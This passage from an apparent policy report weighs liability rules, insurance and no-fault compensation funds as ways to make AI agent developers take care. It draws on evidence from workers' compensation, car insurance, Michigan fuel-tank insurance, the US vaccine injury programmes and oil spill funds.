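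Real policies also have limits. If the insurer can see the check but covers only part of the loss, the check reduces the premium by 1 per cent of the cover. The developer still stands to lose its own $1 billion as well, because the rest of the loss exceeds its assets. The check therefore saves 1 per cent of the cover plus 1 per cent of $1 billion, and this reaches $60 million only when the cover is at least $5 billion. (The figure is slightly higher if the premium comes out of the same $1 billion.)

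If a law required $1 billion of cover, the check would save the developer only $20 million. The law could still make cheaper precautions worthwhile, because the developer would be willing to pay up to $20 million, rather than $10 million, to halve the risk. To choose a minimum level of cover, a government needs at least a rough idea of what the important precautions cost and how much they reduce the risk.

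Under a flat levy with an exclusive remedy, the check saves the developer nothing at first, though fewer accidents might eventually reduce the levy for the whole industry. If twenty equal firms shared the cost, the developer would then save one-twentieth of the $100 million, or $5 million a year, and the other nineteen would save the rest.

If the fund had a right of recourse, the check would save the developer $10 million a year, the same as with no insurance, because the fund could recover at most $1 billion.

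| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from the check | Worth $60 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, assets above $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, $1 billion in assets, no insurance | $10 million | No |
| Negligence, $1 billion in assets, no insurance | $20 million | No |
| Flat levy, victims cannot sue | Nothing | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects the check | $100 million | Yes |
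| $5 billion of cover, premium reflects the check | $60 million | Just |
| Full cover above a $500 million deductible, insurer cannot see the check | $5 million | No |

Accurately pricing the risk therefore makes developers safer only if the price falls when they take more care. If an insurer correctly charges every developer without the check $200 million, but cannot recognise when a developer has installed it, the premium matches the average risk without reducing it.

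### Care and the amount of use

A developer also decides how much to use its agents. Economists call this the level of activity, and it affects total harm even if the developer's care stays the same. For example, a driver who drives twice as far, just as carefully, will cause roughly twice as many accidents.

In Shavell's survey, *z* is the amount of activity and *b*(*z*) the benefit from it. The efficient amount is the point at which

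*b*′(*z*) = *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*L*

so that the benefit of one more use equals the cost of its precautions plus the harm it is expected to cause. (Here *x* and *p* refer to a single use.) Suppose our developer's agents carry out a billion tasks a year, and that precautions and expected harm rise in proportion to the number of tasks. With the check in place, each task costs 6 cents in precautions and 10 cents in expected harm. A task worth less than 16 cents is not worth running.

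Under strict liability, a solvent developer would take into account both the cost of the check and the cost of the accidents that still happen. Under negligence, it would install the check, owe nothing for those accidents and run any task worth more than 6 cents. But under strict liability, a developer with $1 billion and no insurance would skip the check and expect to pay only 2 cents a task, so it would run tasks worth 3 cents that cause 20 cents of harm.

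A flat levy can reduce accidents by reducing how much agents do. If no developer ran the check and each paid 20 cents a task into a fund, users would give up the tasks they valued least, but the remaining tasks would be as dangerous as before. Shavell reaches the same conclusion about compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful a company is. The premium can still stop a company from starting a business that does more harm than good, even if being insured makes the company less careful once it has started.

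A levy works this way only if it rises with use. A fixed annual fee might discourage a company from entering the market, but a company that had already paid it could run another million tasks without paying a larger fee. The fee would also be hardest on small companies, however safe their agents were.

Even a levy on each task can push users towards the less careful developer. Suppose half an industry's tasks run on agents with the check and half on agents without it. The expected harm is 10 cents a task with the check and 20 cents without it, so the fund charges everyone the average of 15 cents. The careful developer pays 21 cents a task, including 6 cents for the check, while its careless rival pays 15 cents. The costs to society, including the check, are 16 cents and 20 cents. The levy reduces the total number of tasks but leaves the more dangerous agent cheaper.

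Customers may correct some of this themselves. Shavell argues that requirements to hold assets or insurance tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, because informed customers will pay more for a safer product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also sees less scope for insurers to improve safety in such cases. But Shavell's argument depends on customers knowing which products are safer. Our clinic would probably pay extra for an agent that never deleted its records, but it can't easily compare agents on this. The case for compulsory cover is strongest for outside victims like the imaging centre, which can't influence the developer through its purchases.

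### Workers' compensation and deaths at work

The best-known evidence that a no-fault scheme can improve safety comes from American workers' compensation. Employers pay for injured workers' medical care and lost wages regardless of fault, and in return workers generally cannot sue them. This bar on lawsuits, known as the exclusive remedy rule, should on its own make employers less careful. But many employers' premiums depend partly on their own accident record, so a business with a poor record pays more (Barth, *Workers' Compensation and the Prevention of Occupational Disease*).

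Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, used a 1982 household survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, and new federal data on deaths at work to examine how death rates and wages varied with the benefits available to injured workers. Higher benefits could make workers less careful, but they also make accidents more expensive for employers by raising their premiums. The effect on employers appeared to outweigh the effect on workers. The estimates imply that death rates would rise by more than 20 per cent without workers' compensation.

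Deaths are a good measure because generous benefits may encourage workers to report minor injuries but will hardly change the number of reported deaths. The 20 per cent figure is uncertain, though, because every American state had a compensation scheme in 1982 and the effect of having none had to be extrapolated from differences in benefits. States or occupations with higher benefits may also have differed in other ways that affected safety.

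Experience rating allows a more direct test, because a small employer pays close to the average rate for its line of work, while a very large employer's rate depends almost entirely on its own claims. If premiums influence safety, an increase in benefits should make large employers take more care than small ones. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* tested this with data from 25 American manufacturing industries. Higher benefits were associated with more injuries, but the increase was smaller in larger firms.

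This result seems to conflict with Moore and Viscusi's, but injury figures, unlike death figures, include the extra claims that better benefits encourage. The theory predicts the difference between large and small firms, but premiums may not be the cause, because large firms may also have more safety staff and better equipment.

Workers can refuse a dangerous job or demand more money for it, whereas a company whose servers are attacked by an AI agent has no such bargain with the agent's developer. *The Economics of Occupational Safety and Health* (Ruser and Butler, 2009) counts the higher wages for dangerous work among the costs that influence an employer's decisions about safety. Moore and Viscusi found that employers also recovered much of the cost of compensation, because workers with better benefits accepted lower wages. A scheme for outside victims would therefore have to provide more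 of the incentive for safety, and developers would find it harder to pass the cost back to the people they endanger.

### Car insurance and road deaths

Car insurance provides evidence about insurers that can observe much less of their customers' behaviour. In the years the main studies cover, an insurer could raise a driver's premium after an accident but could not watch the driver on the road. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many of them introduced compulsory insurance, no-fault rules or both.

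Cohen and Dehejia used the compulsory insurance laws as an instrument, which means they relied only on the changes in insurance that the laws caused. A simple comparison of death rates between states would be misleading, because states with more uninsured drivers may also have worse roads or poorer residents. They also controlled for permanent differences between states and for national changes from year to year. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9 per cent. Each one-point fall in that share led to about 2 per cent more road deaths.

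Together, these figures imply that a typical compulsory insurance law raised deaths by about 5 per cent, but the direct comparison does not show this. Deaths fell slightly after the laws took effect, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. They rose slightly within four years of a law's adoption, which could also be due to chance. When the analysis also included measures to enforce the laws, compulsory insurance itself was associated with more deaths and enforcement with fewer.

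Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once driving without insurance became illegal, which offset some of the extra deaths. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy. An estimate of this kind is essentially the law's effect on deaths divided by its effect on the number of uninsured drivers, so any offset should reduce both results. The difference may come from the years covered, since the figures on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976. We treat the 2 per cent estimate as a sign that moral hazard exists on the roads, but not as a reliable measure of its size.

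Two later studies also fit the theory but do not prove it. *On the Road Again* found that increases in the minimum cover states required between 1982 and 2006 were associated with higher death rates. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) studied laws that allowed unauthorised immigrants to obtain driving licences. Liability cover rose by 1 per cent and claims increased, but the study found no link with deaths or the severity of claims. People with new licences may have driven more, or reported accidents they would once have hidden, so the extra claims do not show that insurance made anyone careless.

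The evidence on no-fault car insurance bears more directly on compensation funds. Under no-fault laws, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries, and victims can sue only if their injuries or costs exceed a threshold. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that these limits on lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6 per cent, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the United States. States with higher thresholds, which block more lawsuits, saw larger increases. The estimated effect was smaller and not statistically significant close to the date of each law's adoption.

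Researchers had argued for two decades about whether no-fault laws increase deaths. Landes reported in 1982 that they did. Zador and Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite, and other researchers found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia point out that most states introduced no-fault rules and compulsory insurance together, and that earlier studies had not separated their effects.

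In *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss studied all the states from 1982 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that a state's accident record had influenced its choice of law. They also found more fatal accidents under no-fault, with estimates ranging from 5.5 to 9.9 per cent, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. About 70 per cent of accident victims in no-fault states could not sue.

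No-fault may still be worth having, because lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. But the road studies suggest that when a scheme removes the right to sue, something else has to replace the incentive to take care that lawsuits provided. This may matter more for AI companies than for drivers, because a careless driver risks injury or death as well as a higher premium, while a developer whose agent damages someone else's computers risks only money, its reputation and perhaps prosecution.

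### New Zealand and Quebec

New Zealand went much further than the American states. Since 1974 a public scheme has paid for almost all accidental injuries, and people with covered injuries generally cannot sue for compensation. There is little evidence on the scheme's effects, although it should be the best test of what happens when a country gives up personal injury lawsuits. Cohen and Dehejia cite a 1989 study by McEwin, which found that no-fault laws in Australia and New Zealand increased road deaths, and a 1992 study by Devlin with a similar result for Quebec.

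McEwin's finding concerns only road accidents and does not separate out the effect in New Zealand. The whole country changed its law at once, so no region kept the old rules for comparison. The evidence does not show that the scheme made hospitals, factories or product manufacturers less careful, or that a country can abolish injury lawsuits without affecting safety.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The closest real-world comparison between a flat-priced fund and risk-rated insurance comes from petrol stations, whose underground tanks can corrode and leak fuel into drinking water. In the late 1980s the American government began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, either through private insurance of at least $1 million per incident or through a state fund. Many owners were small businesses that could not have afforded a serious clean-up, so they were judgment-proof, much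 like our developer.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged the same price for safe and dangerous tanks. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund, and owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost less for tanks that were less likely to leak.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared individual stations over 14 years. After Michigan ended its fund, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent relative to nearby states that kept theirs, mainly because insurers' prices gave owners a financial incentive to close or replace old tanks before they leaked. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million in clean-up costs at an average of $125,000 per leak.

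The design avoids a common problem in insurance research, that risky firms may choose the most generous cover. While a state fund existed, almost every owner preferred it because taxpayers bore much of the cost. When it closed, every owner had to leave. Michigan also expected a larger clean-up problem than other states at the time, so the state is unlikely to have switched because its tanks were already becoming safer.

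Owners with private insurance may have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, which would make their tanks look safer than they were. But hiding a leak was risky, because the penalty for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day and unrepaired leaks tend to get worse. The study also covers only one state's change of policy, and it cannot separate the effect of risk-based prices from every other difference between a public fund and a private insurer.

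Even so, it is stronger evidence for our purposes than the road studies, because it concerns businesses that could harm outsiders and lacked the money to pay for the harm. A related theoretical paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), shows why fines may not have the same effect. A small firm can escape a fine after an accident by declaring bankruptcy, but it has to pay an insurance premium before any accident happens.

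Michigan's insurers had an important advantage over insurers of AI agents. They knew that bare steel tanks corrode and that double-walled tanks of non-corroding material rarely do, and an owner could not replace one type with the other overnight. But an AI developer can change its model, its safeguards or an agent's permissions in an afternoon, after the insurer has set the premium.

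## What have vaccine injury programmes achieved?

The United States has run a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries since 1988. Manufacturers pay the same tax on a dose however safe or risky their vaccine is, and victims have lost most of their right to sue. In theory, that combination gives a company very little financial reason to take care. Congress chose this design because it feared that lawsuits would leave the country without vaccines.

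### Why Congress created the fund

In the late 1970s and 1980s many American parents came to fear the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), known as DTP. Sensational television programmes contributed to the alarm, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from a health policy research group. Families blamed the pertussis component for convulsions and other neurological illness. Vaccine lawsuits between 1980 and 1986 sought $3.6 billion, and two of the three American manufacturers of DTP left the market.

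The lawsuits probably also raised prices. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, compare DTP with a similar vaccine without the pertussis component. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and the other vaccine 74 cents. By 1986 the gap had grown to nearly 96 per cent of DTP's price, most likely because of the cost of lawsuits.

Most families who sued over vaccine injuries lost, according to the law professor Dorit Reiss in *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, a commentary published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 was a compromise that protected manufacturers and doctors from lawsuits and created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) for victims.

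### One claim, step by step

Suppose a teacher has a flu injection at a pharmacy and cannot lift her arm the next morning. Eight months later it still hurts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), she cannot sue the manufacturer or the pharmacist for more than $1,000 until she has gone through the VICP. She files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims, where the Secretary of Health and Human Services defends the case instead of the manufacturer. Government medical staff review her records, and the case goes to one of eight special masters, court officers who act much like judges.

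She next checks the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists 14 injuries, the vaccines associated with each, and how soon the symptoms must begin. Shoulder injuries are on it if the pain starts within 48 hours, so the special master will presume that the injection caused hers. The government can overcome the presumption only by proving that something else was the more likely cause. If the pain had started two weeks later, she would have to prove causation herself, with a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

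She does not have to prove that anyone was careless, although this kind of injury usually comes from a badly placed needle. The money comes from the tax on vaccines, and the pharmacy's costs don't depend on how well its staff give injections.

The special master can award her medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. If she had died, her estate would have received a fixed $250,000. Congress set these amounts in 1986 and has never raised them, although prices have roughly tripled. The fund also pays her lawyer, even if she loses, provided she brought the claim in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The lawyer may not charge her more. A similar rule would greatly help the clinic with the deleted records, because its legal costs could exceed its loss.

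When the court enters judgment, the teacher can accept the award and give up her right to sue, or reject it and go to an ordinary court. She can also withdraw if she has no decision after 240 days. Decisions take two to three years on average, so most petitioners could withdraw, but they now have little to gain from suing.

### What *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* closed off

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a DTP injection in 1992, when she was a baby. Her parents lost in the VICP and then sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. The Act protects manufacturers from claims over "unavoidable" side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The family's lawyers said that a side effect is avoidable when a safer design exists.

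In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to two and held that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Victims can still sue over a contaminated batch or, within limits, over inadequate warnings. After the fund pays a victim, the Act lets it take over only the claims the victim had, and since this ruling those are rarely worth much.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would now make sure manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced. The majority thought Congress had given this job to federal agencies instead of juries. The main question about the programme's effect on safety is whether the agencies do it well enough.

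### How well the fund pays

By 1 August 2026 people had filed 30,096 petitions, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which administers the programme. Almost exactly half of the 26,670 petitions decided (13,310) led to payment. That share understates a petitioner's chances today, because more than 4,300 of the dismissals came in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, when the programme cleared a backlog of autism claims after finding no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism. In the year to September 2025, 80 per cent of decided petitions led to payment.

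About 60 per cent of compensation comes through settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. Even if a vaccine did cause the injury in every paid claim, those claims would amount to about two for every million doses distributed since 2006.

The fund has paid out $5.67 billion, about $5.02 billion to petitioners and $650 million to their lawyers. The programme now costs more to run, relative to what it awards, than those totals suggest. Lawyers received about 5 cents for every dollar that went to petitioners in fiscal 1996 and 45 cents in fiscal 2025. The average award fell from roughly $616,000 to $138,000 over the same period, partly because shoulder injuries were added to the table in 2017, but people with small claims still need lawyers.

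Government lawyers, medical reviewers and the special masters also cost money. KFF puts the programme's total expenses in fiscal 2025 at $314 million, of which petitioners received $143 million. Overheads were therefore roughly $1.20 for each dollar paid to victims, or 75 cents if $63 million in refunds to the fund is excluded. Shavell cites similar estimates for ordinary lawsuits. The VICP does not require victims to prove fault, but deciding claims still seems to be expensive.

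The programme's trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, enough for almost fifteen years of spending at that year's rate, and it earned more from interest than from the vaccine tax. Yet more than 3,400 petitions were waiting for a decision. A higher tax would not shorten that queue, because the law allows only eight special masters to decide petitions, while the number filed each year has risen by 62 per cent in a decade.

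### The fund for Covid-19 vaccines

People who blame a Covid-19 vaccine for an injury have to use a different scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP). Congress created it in 2005 for vaccines, drugs and other products used in public health emergencies, and gave their manufacturers broad immunity from lawsuits.

| | VICP | CICP |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Annual government budgets |
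| Deadline for an injury claim | Three years | One year after receiving the product |
| Standard of proof | Vaccine more likely than not the cause, with a presumption for injuries on the table | "Compelling, reliable, valid" evidence of direct cause, with no table yet for Covid-19 products |
| Who decides | A special master, with appeals to the courts | Agency staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Claimant's lawyer | Paid by the fund | Not paid by the fund |
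| Share of decided claims approved | 80 per cent in fiscal 2025 | 1.5 per cent of Covid-19 claims by June 2026 |

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports 7,407 decisions on Covid-19 claims. Only 109 found the claimant eligible, and 60 people had received money. Another 6,745 claims were pending. The low approval rate is a poor guide to how often the vaccines cause harm, because three-quarters of the decisions were refusals for a missed deadline or missing medical records. When programme staff assessed the medical evidence, they approved about 7 per cent of claims.

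A claimant who falls ill thirteen months after an injection has already missed the filing deadline. The CICP also had little capacity for a pandemic. It received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 in response to Covid-19, according to the GAO, the audit agency of Congress. A faulty update to a popular AI agent could cause a similar surge, with thousands of victims filing claims at once to an office used to handling a few dozen a year.

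The CICP is the clearest example of a scheme in which the manufacturer pays nothing. Taxpayers fund the awards, and most claimants can't sue afterwards. This may have been a reasonable trade-off for getting vaccines quickly in an emergency, but Covid-19 vaccines remain in the scheme until the end of 2029, long after the emergency ended.

### Disputes over what the funds should cover

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, said in 2025 that the VICP had become a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption". KFF notes that he gave no evidence. Kennedy has argued for covering more injuries, including autism, and some of his allies want to add as many as 300 conditions to the programme's injury table.

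The secretary can change the table by regulation, after review by an expert commission and a 180-day public comment period. Such a change can alter who gets paid without any new scientific finding, though opponents could challenge it in court. KFF reports concerns that adding a condition as common as autism could bankrupt the fund. Whoever controls the list of presumed injuries therefore influences the fund's costs more than the manufacturers do.

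The health department also plans a table of presumed injuries for Covid-19 products, which would make some CICP claims much easier to prove. It was due to propose the rule in November 2026 and take comments until January 2027 (CIDRAP, *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*). In October Kennedy launched a wider initiative with a research clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

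A bill from Representatives Lloyd Doggett (Democrat) and Lloyd Smucker (Republican) would address the programme's more obvious faults. It would add special masters, raise the $250,000 caps, extend the filing deadline to five years and move Covid-19 vaccine claims into the VICP. Reiss supports the bill but notes that earlier attempts died in Congress.

### Has the fund made vaccines less safe?

A manufacturer pays a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, which comes to 75 cents for a flu injection and $2.25 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The rate does not depend on how many people a vaccine injures so, as with any flat levy, a manufacturer that makes its product safer pays no less tax.

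Until 1998, the tax on each vaccine matched its expected liability costs, so DTP carried a tax of $4.56 and the version without pertussis 6 cents. But rival manufacturers of the same vaccine paid the same rate.

In the 1990s manufacturers replaced DTP with a safer vaccine that uses only parts of the pertussis bacterium. At today's rates both would carry a tax of $2.25, because both protect against three diseases. The safer vaccine reached the market anyway, even though the Act had already restricted lawsuits. But Japan had introduced such a vaccine in 1981, so neither the litigation of the 1980s nor the fund brought it to American children quickly.

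Philipson and colleagues tested the programme's effect on prices and safety. Between the programme's start and 1995, the pre-tax price of the DTP vaccine fell by 34 per cent in real terms, while the price of the version without pertussis rose slightly. The prices of measles and mumps vaccines, which had also attracted many lawsuits, fell too. This is fairly good evidence that the liability shield made vaccines cheaper.

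Their evidence on safety is weaker. They divided the number of reports of suspected side effects from 1990 to 2006 by the number of children of the recommended age. The five vaccines introduced before the programme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children and the eight later ones averaged 9.3, a difference that could be due to chance. They counted the flu vaccine as a later one, although doctors had used flu vaccines for decades. Leaving it out raises the later average only to 10.3. More importantly, nobody had checked whether the vaccines caused the reported events. Vaccines against different diseases also have different side effects, whatever the liability rule.

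DeLong (2017), in *Is "Delitigation" Associated with a Change in Product Safety?*, found instead that vaccines licensed after the Act had a significantly higher incidence of adverse events than those licensed when consumers could still sue. DeLong attributed the gap to the change in law, using Oaxaca decomposition, which separates the part of a gap between two groups that measured differences can explain from the part they cannot. But the unexplained part may also reflect other changes over the same years, such as doctors becoming more willing to report side effects.

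Neither study settles the question. Every manufacturer in the country lost most of its liability at the same time, so there is no comparison group like the states next to Michigan that kept their fuel tank funds. A second paper, *Can 'delitigation' transform an industry?* (DeLong, 2018), shows that the average stock market return when a company licensed a new vaccine was higher after the Act than before it. That fits Congress's aim of keeping manufacturers in the business, but investors could have expected higher profits from more vaccines, less spending on safety, or both.

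Manufacturers still have an economic motive to make vaccines safe under the Act, because they can lose a product over safety problems. That costs them far more than the 75-cent tax on each dose. In 1999 Wyeth withdrew its rotavirus vaccine about a year after it was licensed, when reports to the government's monitoring system had linked it to bowel obstruction in infants. Critics such as the Heritage Foundation, in *Restoring the Balance Between Children’s Interests and Public Health*, therefore overstate the case when they argue that the Act removed this motive.

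That monitoring system, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, is separate from the compensation fund. Anyone can submit a report, and scientists look for patterns to investigate, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Common questions about vaccine liability*. Before a vaccine reaches the market, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical trials, and the last stage typically involves more than a thousand people. Philipson and colleagues argue that where the FDA already demands more safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce, liability mainly acts as a tax and leaves some people without the product.

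Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) argued against letting courts judge a vaccine's design, because judges see the injured person but not the people the product protects, so their rulings can increase the total risk. The argument is strong for vaccines, since a child who goes without one may catch the disease. But it depends on someone other than the courts weighing the risks and benefits properly, and a manufacturer's own judgement would be a poor substitute for the FDA's.

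### What AI agents have in common with vaccines

A 1999 review, *No-fault vaccine insurance*, suggested that the programme's apparent success might encourage similar plans for other products, including non-medical ones. Proposals for AI funds modelled on the programme have since appeared, but it depends on conditions that mostly do not hold for AI agents.

The most important difference between vaccines and AI agents is that a regulator must approve vaccines. Developers generally release agents based on their own tests, and they can change an agent after release without anything like a new clinical trial. Philipson and colleagues limit their case for removing liability to activities that a public body already oversees. If Congress gave agent developers the protection that *Bruesewitz* gave vaccine manufacturers, a victim could not argue that an agent should have asked for confirmation before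 deleting files, and no agency would have checked whether it did.

A short list of known injuries is easier to imagine. Deleted data and unauthorised payments are common enough that a fund could presume the agent was responsible if, for example, the loss occurred while it had permission to make the change. An intact log can also show which program deleted a file, whereas a medical record often cannot show what caused a seizure. But the Vaccine Injury Table relies on studies of products that stay much the same from one patient to the next. An agent's behaviour changes with a new model, a new tool or a vague instruction, and a list based on last year's incidents would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face.

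Agents also have no good equivalent of a dose. Developers can count tasks, users or computing time, but a levy per task would charge the same for reading a calendar as for sending a payment. Nobody could reliably count the tasks an open-weight model performs on its users' own machines.

Finally, vaccination protects people besides the person who receives it, and American states require several vaccines for school. It is therefore fair for society to compensate the few whom a vaccine injures, and there is a case for protecting manufacturers if nobody would otherwise make the vaccine. Some AI agents may also benefit the wider public, such as those that find security flaws before criminals do, but most work for the customer who pays for them. One chatbot company's bankruptcy also does not amount to a shortage of AI developers. The imaging centre with forty cancelled scans received no benefit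 from the clinic's agent, so it has less reason than a vaccinated patient to accept a capped award in place of its right to sue.

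## What have oil spill funds and nuclear accident cover achieved?

Vaccine manufacturers pay the same tax however many people their products injure. Oil and nuclear schemes, by contrast, are usually layered. The responsible company pays first, then its insurer. If the damage passes a set amount, a fund supported by the whole industry pays next, and sometimes the state does too.

The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear accidents whose members are mostly European, covers damage in three layers. As *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes it, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national layer at least €500 million and the member states together at least €300 million. At those minimums, an accident that does €1.2 billion of damage costs the insurer the same as one that does €700 million. The insurer has no reason to charge for damage above €700 million, so the premium gives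 the operator no incentive to prevent it.

### The American oil spill law

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes the operator of a ship, rig or pipeline strictly liable for a spill. The defences are an act of God, an act of war and the conduct of certain third parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

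The Act covers lost profits as well as clean-up and damaged property. A hotel can claim for cancelled bookings when oil closes a beach it does not own. Courts often reject such claims under ordinary negligence law, as happened to the Californian businesses near the gas leak, so Congress had to include the right to claim in the statute.

In return, the Act limits what an operator owes. Under rates the Coast Guard set in 2023, the limit for a large double-hulled tanker is $2,500 per gross ton, a measure of the ship's internal volume. The operator of a 60,000-gross-ton tanker would therefore owe at most $150 million. The limit does not apply if the spill results from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule, or if the operator fails to report the spill or help with the clean-up. A company that breaks a safety rule to save money therefore risks unlimited liability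 as well as a fine.

Most ships over 300 gross tons must also carry a certificate proving that their owners can pay up to the liability limit. Owners usually obtain a guarantee from an insurer, and victims can claim directly from the guarantor. The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's shipping refused to give these guarantees when the rule took effect in 1994, partly to avoid direct claims. Specialist companies provided them instead; otherwise, many tankers could not have entered American ports.

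Suppose a fisherman loses a catch worth $80,000 to an oil spill. The fisherman first claims against the company responsible. If the company refuses the claim or doesn't settle it within 90 days, the fisherman can sue or apply to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The fund can pay the $80,000 and then recover it from the company. It also pays for spills that nobody can trace to a source. A company that pays more than its liability limit can ask the fund to reimburse the difference.

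The fund's main source of money was a tax of 9 cents on each barrel of oil. The rate was the same whether the ship was new or rusting, so the incentive for safety has to come from the company's liability and the fund's right to recover its payouts from those liable.

The IRS, the US tax agency, confirmed that the tax expired on 31 December 2025. Congress had not revived it by June 2026, according to The Tax Adviser. The tax had lapsed before, from 1995 to 2006 and again in 2019. The fund can manage without it for now. It held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024, and it earned $362 million in interest that year, which was more than it had recently been spending. But the fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on any one incident.

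### Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the Alaskan clean-up and agreed in 1991 to pay the federal and state governments $900 million for the damage to nature. Private victims waited much longer, even though Exxon could always have paid them. In 1994 a jury awarded them $5 billion in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. Exxon appealed for 14 years. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) the Supreme Court reduced the sum to $507.5 million, or about $16,000 for each of some 32,000 claimants before lawyers' fees.

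BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster was far larger. In April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers and releasing more than 100 million gallons of oil. At the time, the Act limited an offshore operator's liability to $75 million on top of clean-up costs. BP said it would not rely on the limit. It would probably have lost that protection anyway, since a federal judge later found it grossly negligent. In June 2010, under pressure from President Obama, BP promised to put $20 billion into a trust over about three and a half years, with no cap on what it might owe beyond that.

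The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, took charge of the claims. The Gulf Coast Claims Facility opened in August 2010 and paid about $6.2 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses in a year and a half. It first made emergency payments, which left recipients free to sue. Claimants could then take a quick final payment of $5,000 for individuals or $25,000 for businesses, with little further paperwork. They could also document their losses and ask for more, or take interim payments while they waited to see how large the losses were. Anyone who accepted a final payment gave up the right to sue.

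This was developer-paid repair on an enormous scale, with an oil company in the developer's place. It was much quicker than the Exxon litigation, but a shrimper who needed money that winter could not easily refuse $5,000. BP was paying Feinberg's firm, and in February 2011 a federal judge ordered the facility to stop calling itself independent of BP. An audit for the Justice Department led to about $64 million in extra payments to roughly 7,300 claimants whose claims the facility had wrongly refused or underpaid.

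In 2012 a court-supervised settlement replaced the facility. BP expected it to cost $7.8 billion, but it cost billions more, and BP complained that the agreed formula compensated businesses for losses the spill had not caused. Victims did not have to wait for BP and the two companies that owned shares in the well to settle how much each owed. BP recovered about $5 billion from those companies.

BP and the other responsible parties paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars, for the Deepwater Horizon spill. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund's present limit of $1.5 billion per incident would have covered about 2 per cent of that. The Congressional Research Service cautions that a similar spill by different companies could turn out differently. A small firm drilling the same well would have gone bankrupt, and most of the loss would have fallen on the victims or taxpayers.

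The Deepwater Horizon disaster is weak evidence about deterrence, because nobody can count the blowouts that fear of liability prevented. But BP was rich and could expect an enormous bill for a blowout, and it was still grossly negligent. Liability may do little to prevent accidents if managers underestimate the chance of one.

### The international funds and the Prestige

Most other maritime countries belong to two treaties agreed in 1992. The first makes a tanker's owner strictly liable, up to about $125 million for the largest ships, and requires insurance for any ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo. Under the second, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay for damage above the owner's limit. Together the two layers provide up to about $280 million per spill. Countries that have joined a Supplementary Fund have about $1 billion available.

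Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea pay into the IOPC Funds in proportion to the oil they receive. The funds collect most of the money after a spill creates a need for it. An oil company that chooses safe ships still pays the same rate. The shipowner's liability limit is also much harder to break than the American one. Victims have to prove that the owner intended the damage or acted recklessly, knowing that it would probably occur.

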